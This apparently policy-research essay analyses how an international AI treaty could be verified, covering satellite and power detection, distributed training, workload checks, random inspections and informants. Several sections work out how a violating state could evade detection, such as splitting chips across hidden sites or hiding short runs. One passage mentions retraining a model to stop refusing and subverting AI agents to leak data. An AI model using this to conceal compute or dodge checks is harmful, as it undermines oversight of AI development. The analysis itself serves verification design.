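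With a 1% false-alarm rate, ten inspection teams that each visited two sites a week would need about 50 weeks to check all 1,003 suspects. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass a ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP in 290 days, or about 41 weeks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) argues that warnings should be reliable and should arrive before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Inspecting every suspect in turn could easily take too long for that. It would also take far more visits than the three or seven a year that Moscow and Washington argued over in 1963. The false-alarm rate would have to be 0.004% to keep the list in this example down to seven suspects.

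Analysts can use high-resolution satellite images to shorten the list before anyone visits a site. A recent image costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars, so imaging all 1,003 suspect sites would cost a few million dollars at most. Many would turn out to be hospitals or known factories. But a successfully disguised site would still look ordinary in these images, or the program would never flag it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) think satellite and infrared images would be most useful alongside inspections of suspect sites, and that well-hidden facilities with strong security would be hard to detect this way.

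### What power records add

Electricity records can help find data centers that look ordinary from above. An office building uses much more power at midday than at midnight, while a data center draws a large and nearly constant amount. An analyst with a utility's records could list the customers whose demand is high and steady, then check what each one does.

Billing meters usually record consumption over 15 minutes or an hour, which averages out the rapid swings of a training run. In those records, a 10 MW cluster looks like any other steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses as customers with similar demand. Cryptocurrency mines are especially close matches because they are also halls of chips running day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United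 States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. The largest reach 500 MW.

Faster measurements of power use might distinguish a cryptocurrency mine from a training run. Chips that train a model together pause at the same moment, which mining machines have no reason to do because they work independently. But someone would first have to suspect the site, then install instruments on the right power line.

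Ordinary data centers also add to the number of suspect sites. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. They thought the first figure was probably too low because their data lacked many Chinese sites and private company facilities. Developers have built a lot since then, so both ranges are out of date, but they still show how quickly the number of data centers rises as the minimum size falls.

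The main weakness of power records is that someone has to hand them over. Satellites can photograph a country without its consent, which is why Wasil and colleagues classify remote sensing as a method a government can use alone. A state running a secret program could alter its power records or order the utility to withhold them. It could also generate the power on site, so that the utility would have no record of it. Accurate records would still help check satellite images, because a building that looks like a warehouse should not use as much electricity as a paper mill.

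### How small a site can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten considered how these methods would perform against four sizes of facility. For simplicity, they assume about 1 kW per H100e.

| Size | Cooling visible from outside | No attempt to hide it | Active concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e (100 MW) | Many large cooling towers or chillers | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but nobody could rule it out |
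| 10,000 H100e (10 MW) | Large towers or chillers beside a small building | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Nobody could rule it out |
| 1,000 H100e (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 H100e (0.1 MW) | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | No distinctive features | Harder still |

Cooling equipment explains the sharp drop between 10,000 and 1,000 H100e. Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A smaller data center can use the same chillers as a supermarket or an office block, and one with 100 H100e needs only the kind of packaged air-conditioning units found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

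Satellites' inability to find small sites matters more if the ceiling is low. With a ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP, a site small enough to escape detection is too slow to be a serious threat, since even 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need eight years to reach it. With the MIRI draft's ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP, 1,000 H100s running at the same rate could pass it in 29 days, and the 100 in the shipping container could do so in 290. Enforcing a low ceiling therefore depends almost entirely on chip tracking, inspections and informants, because satellites have little chance of finding the smallest clusters that could break it.

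The estimates for hidden sites are the least certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that how much active concealment could achieve is very uncertain, and few researchers have studied it. Their 10,000 H100e limit rests on Clymer's analysis alone. That analysis is evidence that sites of that size can be detected, but it doesn't establish that smaller ones can't be. Analysts might find them with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have sensors and methods that no public study describes. The limit may therefore be too pessimistic for undisguised sites, and there is little public evidence of how far off it could be for disguised ones.

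The limit also shifts as chips improve, because outside observers detect a site's power use and heat. A 10 MW site, including its cooling, can support only about 5,000 to 6,000 H100s if it uses power like a typical cluster. At the average efficiency of Google's Omaha site in 2026, the same 10 MW supports about 7,000 H100e, and at the efficiency projected for late 2028 it would support 19,000. A site with 19,000 H100e could pass the MIRI ceiling in a day and a half, though it would need about four years to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP.

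## Training without one large hidden site

Satellites have trouble finding small sites, so a state with 100,000 hidden chips could split them among many buildings and train one model across all of them. It could also leave the chips in a declared data center and hide only what they are doing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains why the first option worries regulators: AI training has been attractive to govern because it took place in large, easily detected data centers owned by a few companies.

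### Why distance slows training

In each step of a training run, the chips divide a batch of data among themselves, and each calculates how the parameters should change to fit its share better. The chips then combine their results so that they all begin the next step with the same model. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips normally do this several times a second. This works inside a data center, where the links are very fast, but over a slow link the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

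Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long they would wait if each site held a full copy of the model:

$$\text{time per exchange} = \frac{2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{\text{link speed}}$$

The factor of 2 is there because each site uploads its own result and then downloads the combined one. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at 32 bits each, a site would send 21.5 trillion bits and receive as many. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, one exchange would take about eight days. Training the model took around 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take more than 5,000 years if there were one per step.

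Researchers have found ways to exchange much less data. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps. The sites then average the changes to their copies and use the result to update a shared model. They can also round the numbers they send from 32 bits to as few as 4. The table applies Epoch AI's formula to DeepSeek-V3 at two link speeds. The faster one, 25 gigabits per second, is the most that MIRI's draft allows between small clusters before counting them as one cluster.

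| How sites exchange results | Total waiting at 60 Mbit/s | Total waiting at 25 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, 32 bits | 5,300 years | 13 years |
| Every 500 steps, 32 bits | 11 years | 9 days |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 16 months | 28 hours |

Sites can also keep training while an exchange is under way, which hides some of the remaining delay.

Exchanging less often makes the model worse, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. The original DiLoCo experiments found only a small loss of quality when the copies exchanged every 500 steps, but *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found a larger one. In its tests with eight groups of chips on a slow network, exchanging every 100 steps kept the chips busy 36% of the time, and exchanging every 500 steps raised this to 74%. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 18.65 to 22.67. At 1,000 steps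 it reached 28.17. Its setup differed substantially from DiLoCo's, so it's unclear which result is the better guide to a frontier run.

Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that also avoids waiting for the slowest site. A central program combines results from whichever groups of chips are ready, and late groups catch up afterwards. The researchers report that the resulting models perform about as well as conventionally trained ones. Splitting the chips into groups also limits the damage from breakdowns, which would stop a single cluster of 100,000 chips about every half hour. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year on average, one tightly connected cluster did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for 16 separate groups. The experiments on real chips used only thousands of them.

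### What distributed runs have achieved

By the end of 2025, three startups, Prime Intellect, Pluralis Research and Nous Research, had carried out the largest initial training runs over the internet. These runs used between $6 \times 10^{22}$ and $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in such runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, distributed runs would catch up in five and a half years.

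Epoch AI doubts that the startups will catch up this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips. It is optimistic that slow links won't prevent much larger runs. Its doubt about the startups is less reassuring when applied to a state with 100,000 hidden chips, which has already solved the chip problem.

The largest active network Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, was performing $9 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second. At that speed it would pass the lowest proposed ceiling, MIRI's $10^{24}$ FLOP, in 13 days, but it would take 35 years to pass a ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP.

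Distributed training needs more operations to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group of chips to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster. The table applies this rule to 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

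| Number of sites | H100s per site | Compute needed for the same model | Time to match a model trained with Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1× | 145 days |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.6× | 230 days |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.5× | 1 year |
| 6,250 | 16 | 5.5× | 2.2 years |

Everything beyond eight sites is extrapolation, and the times assume that the links are fast enough to keep the chips busy. Even so, dividing the chips among ten sites looks like a serious option. The state would lose a little over a third of its effective compute, but outsiders couldn't rule out hidden sites of that size, and the state could lay its own fiber between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a far larger run, using 10 gigawatts at a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart.

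Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Most of the computation goes into producing trial attempts, which each site can do on its own with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 groups of chips to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The chips producing the attempts did four times as much computation as those updating the model. A state improving an existing model would lose less by scattering its chips than a state training a new model from scratch.

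### The gap in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100e from registration so that ordinary owners don't break the rules by accident. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) examines whether a state could join thousands of these exempt clusters into one training network. The draft treaty already forbids this by counting the network as one cluster. But an inspector who found one of the small clusters would see a set of chips that looked legal, and its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

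The drafters had relied on the limit of 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center but slower than the links between AI chips. To test this, the researcher built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks. The results led MIRI to also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing speed is below the threshold.

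The change matters because of chips like the H20, which has 96 GB of memory but only about a seventh of an H100's speed. The old rule would have allowed an unregistered cluster of about 107 H20s, with over 10,000 GB of memory in total, while the new one allows only 13.

In the simplest kind of distributed training, every site holds a complete copy of the model, so the memory at each site limits the model's size. DeepSeek-V3's parameters alone take 1,342 GB in 16-bit format, and training needs several times more memory for intermediate results. A state limited to 1,280 GB per site would have to train a smaller model or divide one copy among several sites, which would then have to exchange data during every training step.

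MIRI estimates that the memory limit forces a violator to use five times as many sites and nearly doubles the cost of a frontier-scale run. Both figures come from simulating networks larger than any that exist. The new limit also doesn't help against a violator with ten hidden sites of 10,000 chips each, because those sites were already illegal under the old definition and the difficulty is finding them.

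### More sites to keep secret

A site with 16 H100s needs about 30 kW, including cooling, so analysts would have little chance of identifying it from satellite images. But for 100,000 chips, the state would need 6,250 such sites, each with an electricity supply, an internet connection and someone to let technicians in. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, the network would have about 47 interruptions a day. If one in five needed a repair on site, technicians would make nine or ten visits a day, or more than 7,000 over a 2.2-year run.

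MIRI expects a frontier-scale network to need tens of thousands of sites, and thinks the initial roundup of chips would leave few to scatter among them. It also thinks some of the many technicians might report what they had seen, especially since the treaty would protect and reward them. Inspectors who visited one site might find evidence connecting it to the rest, although the state could make this difficult. MIRI concludes that a violator would be highly unlikely to keep the operation secret.

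That seems right for tens of thousands of sites. Suppose that discovering any one site would expose the whole program, and that each site's chance of discovery is independent. To have an even chance of staying hidden, a state with 6,250 sites would need to keep the risk of discovery at each one below about 1 in 9,000. With ten sites, the risk could be as high as 1 in 15. These assumptions overstate the scattered network's disadvantage, because finding 16 chips in a basement wouldn't prove much, while finding 10,000 in a disguised factory would be very hard to explain. But the difference in required odds is still large, which is one reason to think a state aiming for a powerful model would prefer a handful of medium-sized sites.

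If the limit were as low as $10^{24}$ FLOP, about 63 sites with 16 H100s each could pass it in a month, and 63 sites are much easier to keep secret than 6,250.

### Checking work in a declared data center

A state that uses a declared data center has to hide only the nature of the work, not the chips, the power supply or the staff. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task in two: confirming that the declared work is what the operator says it is, and that the chips aren't doing anything else.

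Inspectors would first count the chips, compare serial numbers with factory records and note how the servers are connected. These checks would give an upper limit on how much computation the site could perform. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and location of computing power among the things states could check now or soon.

Power meters would then show how hard the chips are working. If a site has 100,000 chips and reports using only 80,000, the other 20,000 should be drawing little power. Finer measurements may also reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. In laboratory tests described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a monitor that measured the electric current supplied to a chip flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals containing prohibited training. The monitor compares the current with an earlier recording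 of permitted work, so it is reliable only if that recording is authentic. The tests also did not establish how stable the measurements are over time or how often the monitor would raise false alarms.

Inspectors could also attach network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. Training across many servers usually requires them to exchange far more data than answering users' queries does, so heavy traffic between supposedly independent servers would need an explanation.

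Inspectors would check the declared work by rerunning samples of it. The operator would keep records of every job and give the inspectors a short code calculated from each record. If the operator later altered a record, it would no longer match its code. Inspectors would choose records at random, rerun those jobs on a separate cluster and compare the results. The same job can give slightly different numbers on different runs, so they would have to agree in advance on how large a difference to accept.

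Reruns could expose a company's code or a government's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a "mutually verified data center" whose hardware both sides have examined. It would do the comparison and report only whether the work followed the rules.

Finally, the inspectors would add up all the declared work and compare it with what the power and network measurements imply. A state could try to hide a banned run within the margin of error. At a site with a million H100s, a 1% error equals 10,000 chips, which could be too few to exceed a high limit but enough to exceed a low one.

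Inspectors would have to be on site for all this, to check that nobody has moved chips or tampered with the sensors, and to interview staff. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the remaining option would be to shut the site down.

### Which checks are ready

| Check | Ready to use? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Logging built into the chips | No | Security features that both sides trust; some existing chips may need replacing |
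| Network taps | No | Devices that both sides accept, and a way to match the traffic to declared work |
| Power sensors and reruns | No | Better estimates of what each job should need, and trusted clusters for the reruns |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Mostly | Evidence that they work against a determined state |
| Inspectors and shutdown | Yes | Governments' consent |

The first four rows follow Baker and colleagues, who expected that the technical checks could be circumvented until researchers made substantial progress, but found plausible ways to address every problem they identified. Harack and colleagues also judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on computation in data centers, but that a few years of serious effort could make it possible.

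More than a year later, that work is still under way. In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers discussed reruns, power sensors and related methods at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). A survey published on December 1, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy. David (in Somerville), who wrote the survey under that name and disclaims expertise, thinks a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centers turn back on.

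Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace some of the trust in hardware. They let someone show that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the data or code. However, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that, according to recent analyses, such proofs are impractical at the scale of frontier training. Existing regulations based on training compute still rely on developers' own reports.

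The checks would be easier if a treaty temporarily banned all training and limited declared data centers to running approved models. Inspectors would then have to detect whether any training was happening, not measure how much. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends starting this way and adding verified training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into this approach. Verifying limited training is harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

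### Why random checks favor the inspectors

Inspectors don't need to examine everything a data center does. They can choose a chip and a minute at random and ask the operator to account for what that chip was doing. If a banned run takes up a share $s$ of the site's total chip time, and a check that lands on it always exposes it, the chance of detecting it with $k$ checks is

$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

| Share of chip time used for the banned run | Checks for a 50% chance of detection | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
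|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of the work that is banned, not on the size of the data center. If a check that lands on banned work has only a one-in-ten chance of recognizing it, inspectors need about ten times as many checks as they would if every such check recognized it.

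A single failure may reveal a state's secret training program, whereas someone breaking into a computer network can usually fail many times and try again. At a site with a million H100s, a run that needed 100,000 of them for 290 days would take up 10% of the chip time. Even with one random check a week, it would have about a 1% chance of going unnoticed.

Short runs are harder to catch. If the ceiling were $10^{24}$ FLOP, the state could exceed it by using 1% of the site for three days. With one check a day, the state would have a 97% chance of escaping detection during the run. Inspectors would need about 100 checks a day for a 95% chance of detecting the run before it ended.

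They could keep the records and check them again later with better software, so the state would also have to worry about detection methods that don't exist yet. But a late discovery doesn't undo the training, and the state may need only one successful run. The parameters of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 fit on a single large drive, and closing the site won't recover a copy that someone has already carried out.

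This objection makes a large difference to how severe the penalty has to be. Let $G$ be what the state gains from the model, $C$ the cost of being caught and $p$ the chance of detection. If detection stops the run before the model is useful, the state gains only when it escapes, so cheating pays if

$$(1 - p) \times G > p \times C$$

If inspectors detect the run only after the state has a finished model, the state keeps the gain $G$ either way, and cheating is worthwhile if $G > p \times C$, where $p$ is the chance of detection and $C$ is the penalty. With a 95% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter cheating is just over 1/19 of the gain if detection stops the run before it finishes, but more than the whole gain if detection comes afterward. A government that expected a decisive military advantage might not fear any penalty that large. Random checks are therefore a much more convincing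 deterrent under a high ceiling, where inspectors have months to stop the run.

The parties would also have to deal with honest errors. If one genuine record in 10,000 failed to match because of a faulty chip or a software bug, 100 checks a day would produce a false alarm about every 100 days. Without an agreed procedure for investigating false alarms, a state caught cheating could blame a malfunction, or a harmless fault could wreck the agreement.

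### When one government runs the site and regulates it

Under ordinary regulation, a company operates the data center and its government checks it. If the government is running a secret program, its regulator may certify false inventories or ignore the banned run. If the state makes the reference recording for the current-measuring monitor, it could include the prohibited work, and even a very accurate monitor would then classify that work as normal.

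The other country would therefore need its own evidence. Harack and colleagues distinguish the Prover, which tries to show it is complying, from the Verifier, which judges the evidence. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would be a Prover for its own data centers and a Verifier for the other's. Neither could rely on the other's national regulator, so foreign inspectors would have to take part in the inventory, and both sides would have to examine the sensors and the equipment used for reruns.

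Governments will find this hardest to accept at military and intelligence sites, where measurements that reveal a banned run might also reveal other secrets. But exempting those sites would leave an obvious place to train a banned model. Harack and colleagues assume that a future treaty may have to cover military and intelligence sites, and favor automated checks that disclose as little as possible.

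If a state refused that access, other countries could learn little about the work inside, because satellites and power estimates don't show what a calculation is for. They could insist on a shutdown instead, and thermal images would help them confirm it without the regulator's cooperation. But the state would still have the chips and could switch them back on.

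## Staff, spies and defectors

If a state keeps inspectors away from its chips, the best evidence of how the chips are being used may come from someone who works with them. A secret program needs people to build and guard the site, train the model and repair the servers. Any of them could help a foreign government, intentionally or not.

### Who would have to know

Few people can train a frontier model. To estimate how many, Scher and colleagues counted the contributors developers listed for six leading models. OpenAI named 470 for GPT-5, Google 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 and Meta 559 for Llama 3. The lists for three Chinese models were much shorter, with 199 names for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. The total is 2,708, which they raised to about 5,000 because companies such as Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough to count.

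They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. David Luan, who ran an AI research lab at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget. A MIRI researcher guesses that if the top 500 stopped work, training methods would improve at about a third of their current pace, but calls this an uncertain gut estimate. At that pace, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 1.4-fold a year instead of about threefold.

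A secret program that copies known methods could do without most of the top 500. The Chinese lists suggest that a team of fewer than 200 people can train a model close to the frontier, although such lists leave out the people who built the data center.

Nobody has published a staffing plan for a hidden cluster, so the table gives rough estimates for a site with 100,000 H100s. The developer range is based on the Chinese lists, and the others are guesses based on the size of commercial data center projects.

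| Group | People | What they would know |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaders and security officials | 20–50 | The purpose |
| Model developers | 100–200 | The purpose |
| Cluster engineers and technicians | 100–300 | That the site holds a large AI cluster |
| Builders and equipment installers | 500–2,000 | That the building has heavy power and cooling |
| Suppliers, brokers and shippers | 50–200 | One part of the equipment |
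| Power officials | 10–50 | That a customer uses a lot of electricity |
| Guards and other site staff | 100–300 | That outsiders must stay out |

On these figures, roughly 900 to 3,100 people would see some part of the program, but only 120 to 250 would have to know what it was for. Builders make up more than half of the total, and most of them would leave before training began.

States have kept secrets from much larger workforces. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. Operators at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, could run their machines by watching a dial and turning a knob, without knowing what the machines separated. Harry Truman learned the details of the project only after he became president.

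The size of a training run is harder to hide from AI developers. Anyone who launches a run knows how many chips it uses and roughly how long it will take, and can quickly work out the total FLOP. But they may not know that the run breaks the agreement. The government could falsely tell them that the site is on the declared list and that foreign inspectors have approved the work. Publishing the list would let a worried technician check whether the site is on it, though governments may not want to reveal the addresses of sensitive sites.

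### When researchers disappear

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for reactions to his work on nuclear fission. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. The Americans had restricted publication to protect the secret, but Flyorov concluded from the missing papers that the physicists were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin that April.

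An intelligence service could look for the same thing today by comparing lists of authors, conference programs and professional profiles from one year to the next, then trying to find out what happened to the people who dropped out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that agencies start with the individuals and organizations most likely to do banned research, and look for them through financial records of hiring, intercepted messages, and interviews with researchers and people close to them.

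This works better when the service follows a small group of leading researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If 5% of them stop appearing each year because they retire, change fields or join companies that don't publish, that is 3,500 people, and another 150 who left for a secret project wouldn't stand out. Among the 500 most important researchers, the same 5% would be only 25, so if 30 more vanished in one country, someone would probably notice.

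A government that expected this could leave its researchers in visible jobs. They could keep teaching and publishing papers on medical AI, which the MIRI draft permits, while spending most of the week on the secret program. They might publish less, but so do many researchers after a promotion, so a drop in output would not be clear evidence of secret work.

Researchers could also more easily join a secret program unnoticed in the first months of an agreement. A ban on frontier research would put thousands of people out of their current jobs at once, and foreign agencies would have to work out which of them had really moved to other work. For this reason, the MIRI draft would have governments monitor the jobs and whereabouts of former frontier researchers, interview them, and place American and Chinese auditors in organizations that used to do such research. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues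 cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. A researcher with a good salary and a known employer has less reason to join a secret program and is easier to track.

### How many people AI agents can replace

A state could reduce the number of people who know the secret by giving more of the work to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The most detailed public figures on this come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November report on the company's own research staff. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from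 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate.

Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. A secret program could therefore have agents watch the cluster overnight, but it would still need engineers to get the model working for its users.

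OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports a median answer of 40% among 101 people. If that trade reflects what the agents contribute, 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, and a state would need 60 to 120 developers instead of the 100 to 200 in the staffing table.

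A second measurement gives a similar answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. If output were proportional to staff numbers, a team 1.9 times as productive could keep its old pace with 47% fewer people. METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 implies a cut of 33% to 64%. The Rundown AI notes that METR had no controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Research output isn't proportional to staff numbers either, so both estimates of the savings are crude.

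Replacing 40% of the developers with AI agents would cut the number of people who must know the project's purpose by about a third, from 120–250 to 80–170. Total staff would fall by less than 5%, because AI agents can't pour concrete, replace a broken cable or guard a gate.

Agents are also weaker at deciding what to try. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor data, and they rarely changed course after the first day. Two cases are too few to settle much, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers.

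The split suits a state that wants to copy a known model, because that takes a lot of well-defined engineering, which agents do well and are quickly getting better at. A state trying to get ahead would still need people with good research judgment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. But agents had already replaced some support staff. Teams that held office hours to fix colleagues' experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. People may also lose their advantage in judgment, since OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

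The agents need chips of their own. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. For 120 developers, that would be $288,000 a day, enough to rent about 4,800 H100s at $2.50 an hour. The agents would need fewer chips than that, because list prices include a profit. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could spare that many. The state could run an open-weight model on them, so no foreign company would see its prompts.

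AI agents won't defect for money, but they may not be loyal. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing models to refuse to help break international agreements, which they think is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work. A state that had a model's parameters might be able to train it to stop refusing. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies the methods of staff vetting to AI, warns that a hostile state could subvert an organization's AI systems and make them leak information. Agents also keep logs, so a foreign agency that broke into the network might find a written record of nearly everything the program had tried, which 40 researchers could never recount from memory.

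### Recruited agents and intercepted messages

Intelligence services usually look for a person who already has access and a reason to cooperate, such as debt, resentment, fear or conviction. A cluster engineer would be a good recruit, and so would a supplier, who knows less but is easier to meet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that suppliers' documents could reveal a hidden data center, because data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and that news reports or social media posts about its construction could also reveal it.

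Agencies could also run sting operations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that investigators pose as a secret project to see which researchers agree to join and which chip owners offer to rent or sell it chips. This might work well against a private group, but it is less useful against a government that recruits inside its own institutes, because researchers there can ask the security service whether an offer from an unknown project is genuine.

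Intercepted messages can reveal a program even when nobody mentions AI. If 150 researchers start calling home from the same industrial town, that pattern alone may justify a closer look at the town. A careful state would ban personal phones at the site and carry its data on private fiber. It could do the same for ten sites, but each fiber link would add equipment that could be tapped and people who know the route.

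Hacking the cluster could produce the most convincing evidence, because the training records would show the number of chips, the dates and the total computation. Disconnecting the cluster from the internet makes this harder but not impossible. The Stuxnet worm, which investigators identified in 2010, reached the isolated computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and damaged about a thousand centrifuges, probably after someone carried it in on a portable drive. Better AI could help the intruders. OpenAI's September report describes preliminary evidence that its Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities by the company's own definition. But the suspected state could use similar models to find the vulnerabilities in its own network first.

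The most alarming account of poor secrecy at AI developers is about American companies. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 people on behalf of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. The interviewees included researchers, executives, former intelligence officers and special forces operators. Harris and Harris conclude that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has sources or access inside them. After earlier interviews, they had reported that foreign states were regularly stealing model parameters.

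Some of Harris and Harris's evidence is public, including the case of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese companies and a Chinese hacking group's attempts to trick OpenAI employees. Much of the rest comes from anonymous interviews, and parts of the published text are blacked out. They want much stronger security and possibly a national superintelligence project, so they are likely to stress the weaknesses. But even if they are only partly right, China would have a good chance of learning about a secret training run at one of these American companies.

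The security they recommend would change that. It includes a new data center with protection built in from the start and equipment that doesn't depend on Chinese factories. The measures that keep a rival from stealing a model would also keep the rival from learning that the model exists. A government that tightened security for good reasons would therefore look more suspicious to its treaty partners, and could cheat more easily if it later decided to.

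A closed state starts with more of this protection. It can watch foreign diplomats, limit its researchers' travel and read their messages, so a foreign officer may never get to speak to a cluster engineer alone. Recruiting there is also dangerous. Between late 2010 and the end of 2012, China killed or imprisoned roughly 20 of the CIA's informants and crippled a network that had taken years to build. Interception is also harder when the state owns the telephone companies and can put sensitive staff on separate lines. Intrusion depends less on personal contact, so it matters relatively more in a closed state, but someone may still have to bring the first device inside.

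### Defectors and whistleblowers

Some people would come forward without being recruited. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews both have strong precedents and are likely to be effective. Koopmanschap and Barten also recommend whistleblower programs to find hidden data centers that other methods miss.

The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so inspectors would need 50 years to visit 1,000 suspect buildings. An informant who names the right building would reduce that to one visit. Once the council has approved an inspection, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and the inspectors can search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. A state could wipe its records in that time, but it couldn't remove 3,900 racks of servers.

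The MIRI draft protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including officials, contractors, suppliers and their families. It bans retaliation, cancels secrecy contracts that would stop them from reporting, and provides anonymous channels, asylum and safe passage out of the country. Scher and colleagues added these protections partly because international nuclear safeguards do not protect informants from their own governments. The asylum provision has precedents in American law. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year with their families, and a 1992 law set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

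Whether people would use these channels depends on what they believe. Scher and colleagues hope that staff who fear superintelligence would want to stop it. But a state can choose staff who don't share that fear, or who think a rival is cheating and their own country has to keep up. Money might persuade some of these staff to use the channels anyway. The draft makes rewards optional because governments may see them as paying citizens to betray their country.

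Rewards would also attract false reports. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used the story to help justify the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted that he had made it up. Inspectors could check most claims about AI by visiting the building, but with 20 visits a year, they could not waste many on false reports. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests research into lie detection as an extra check. Existing methods have a poor record. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

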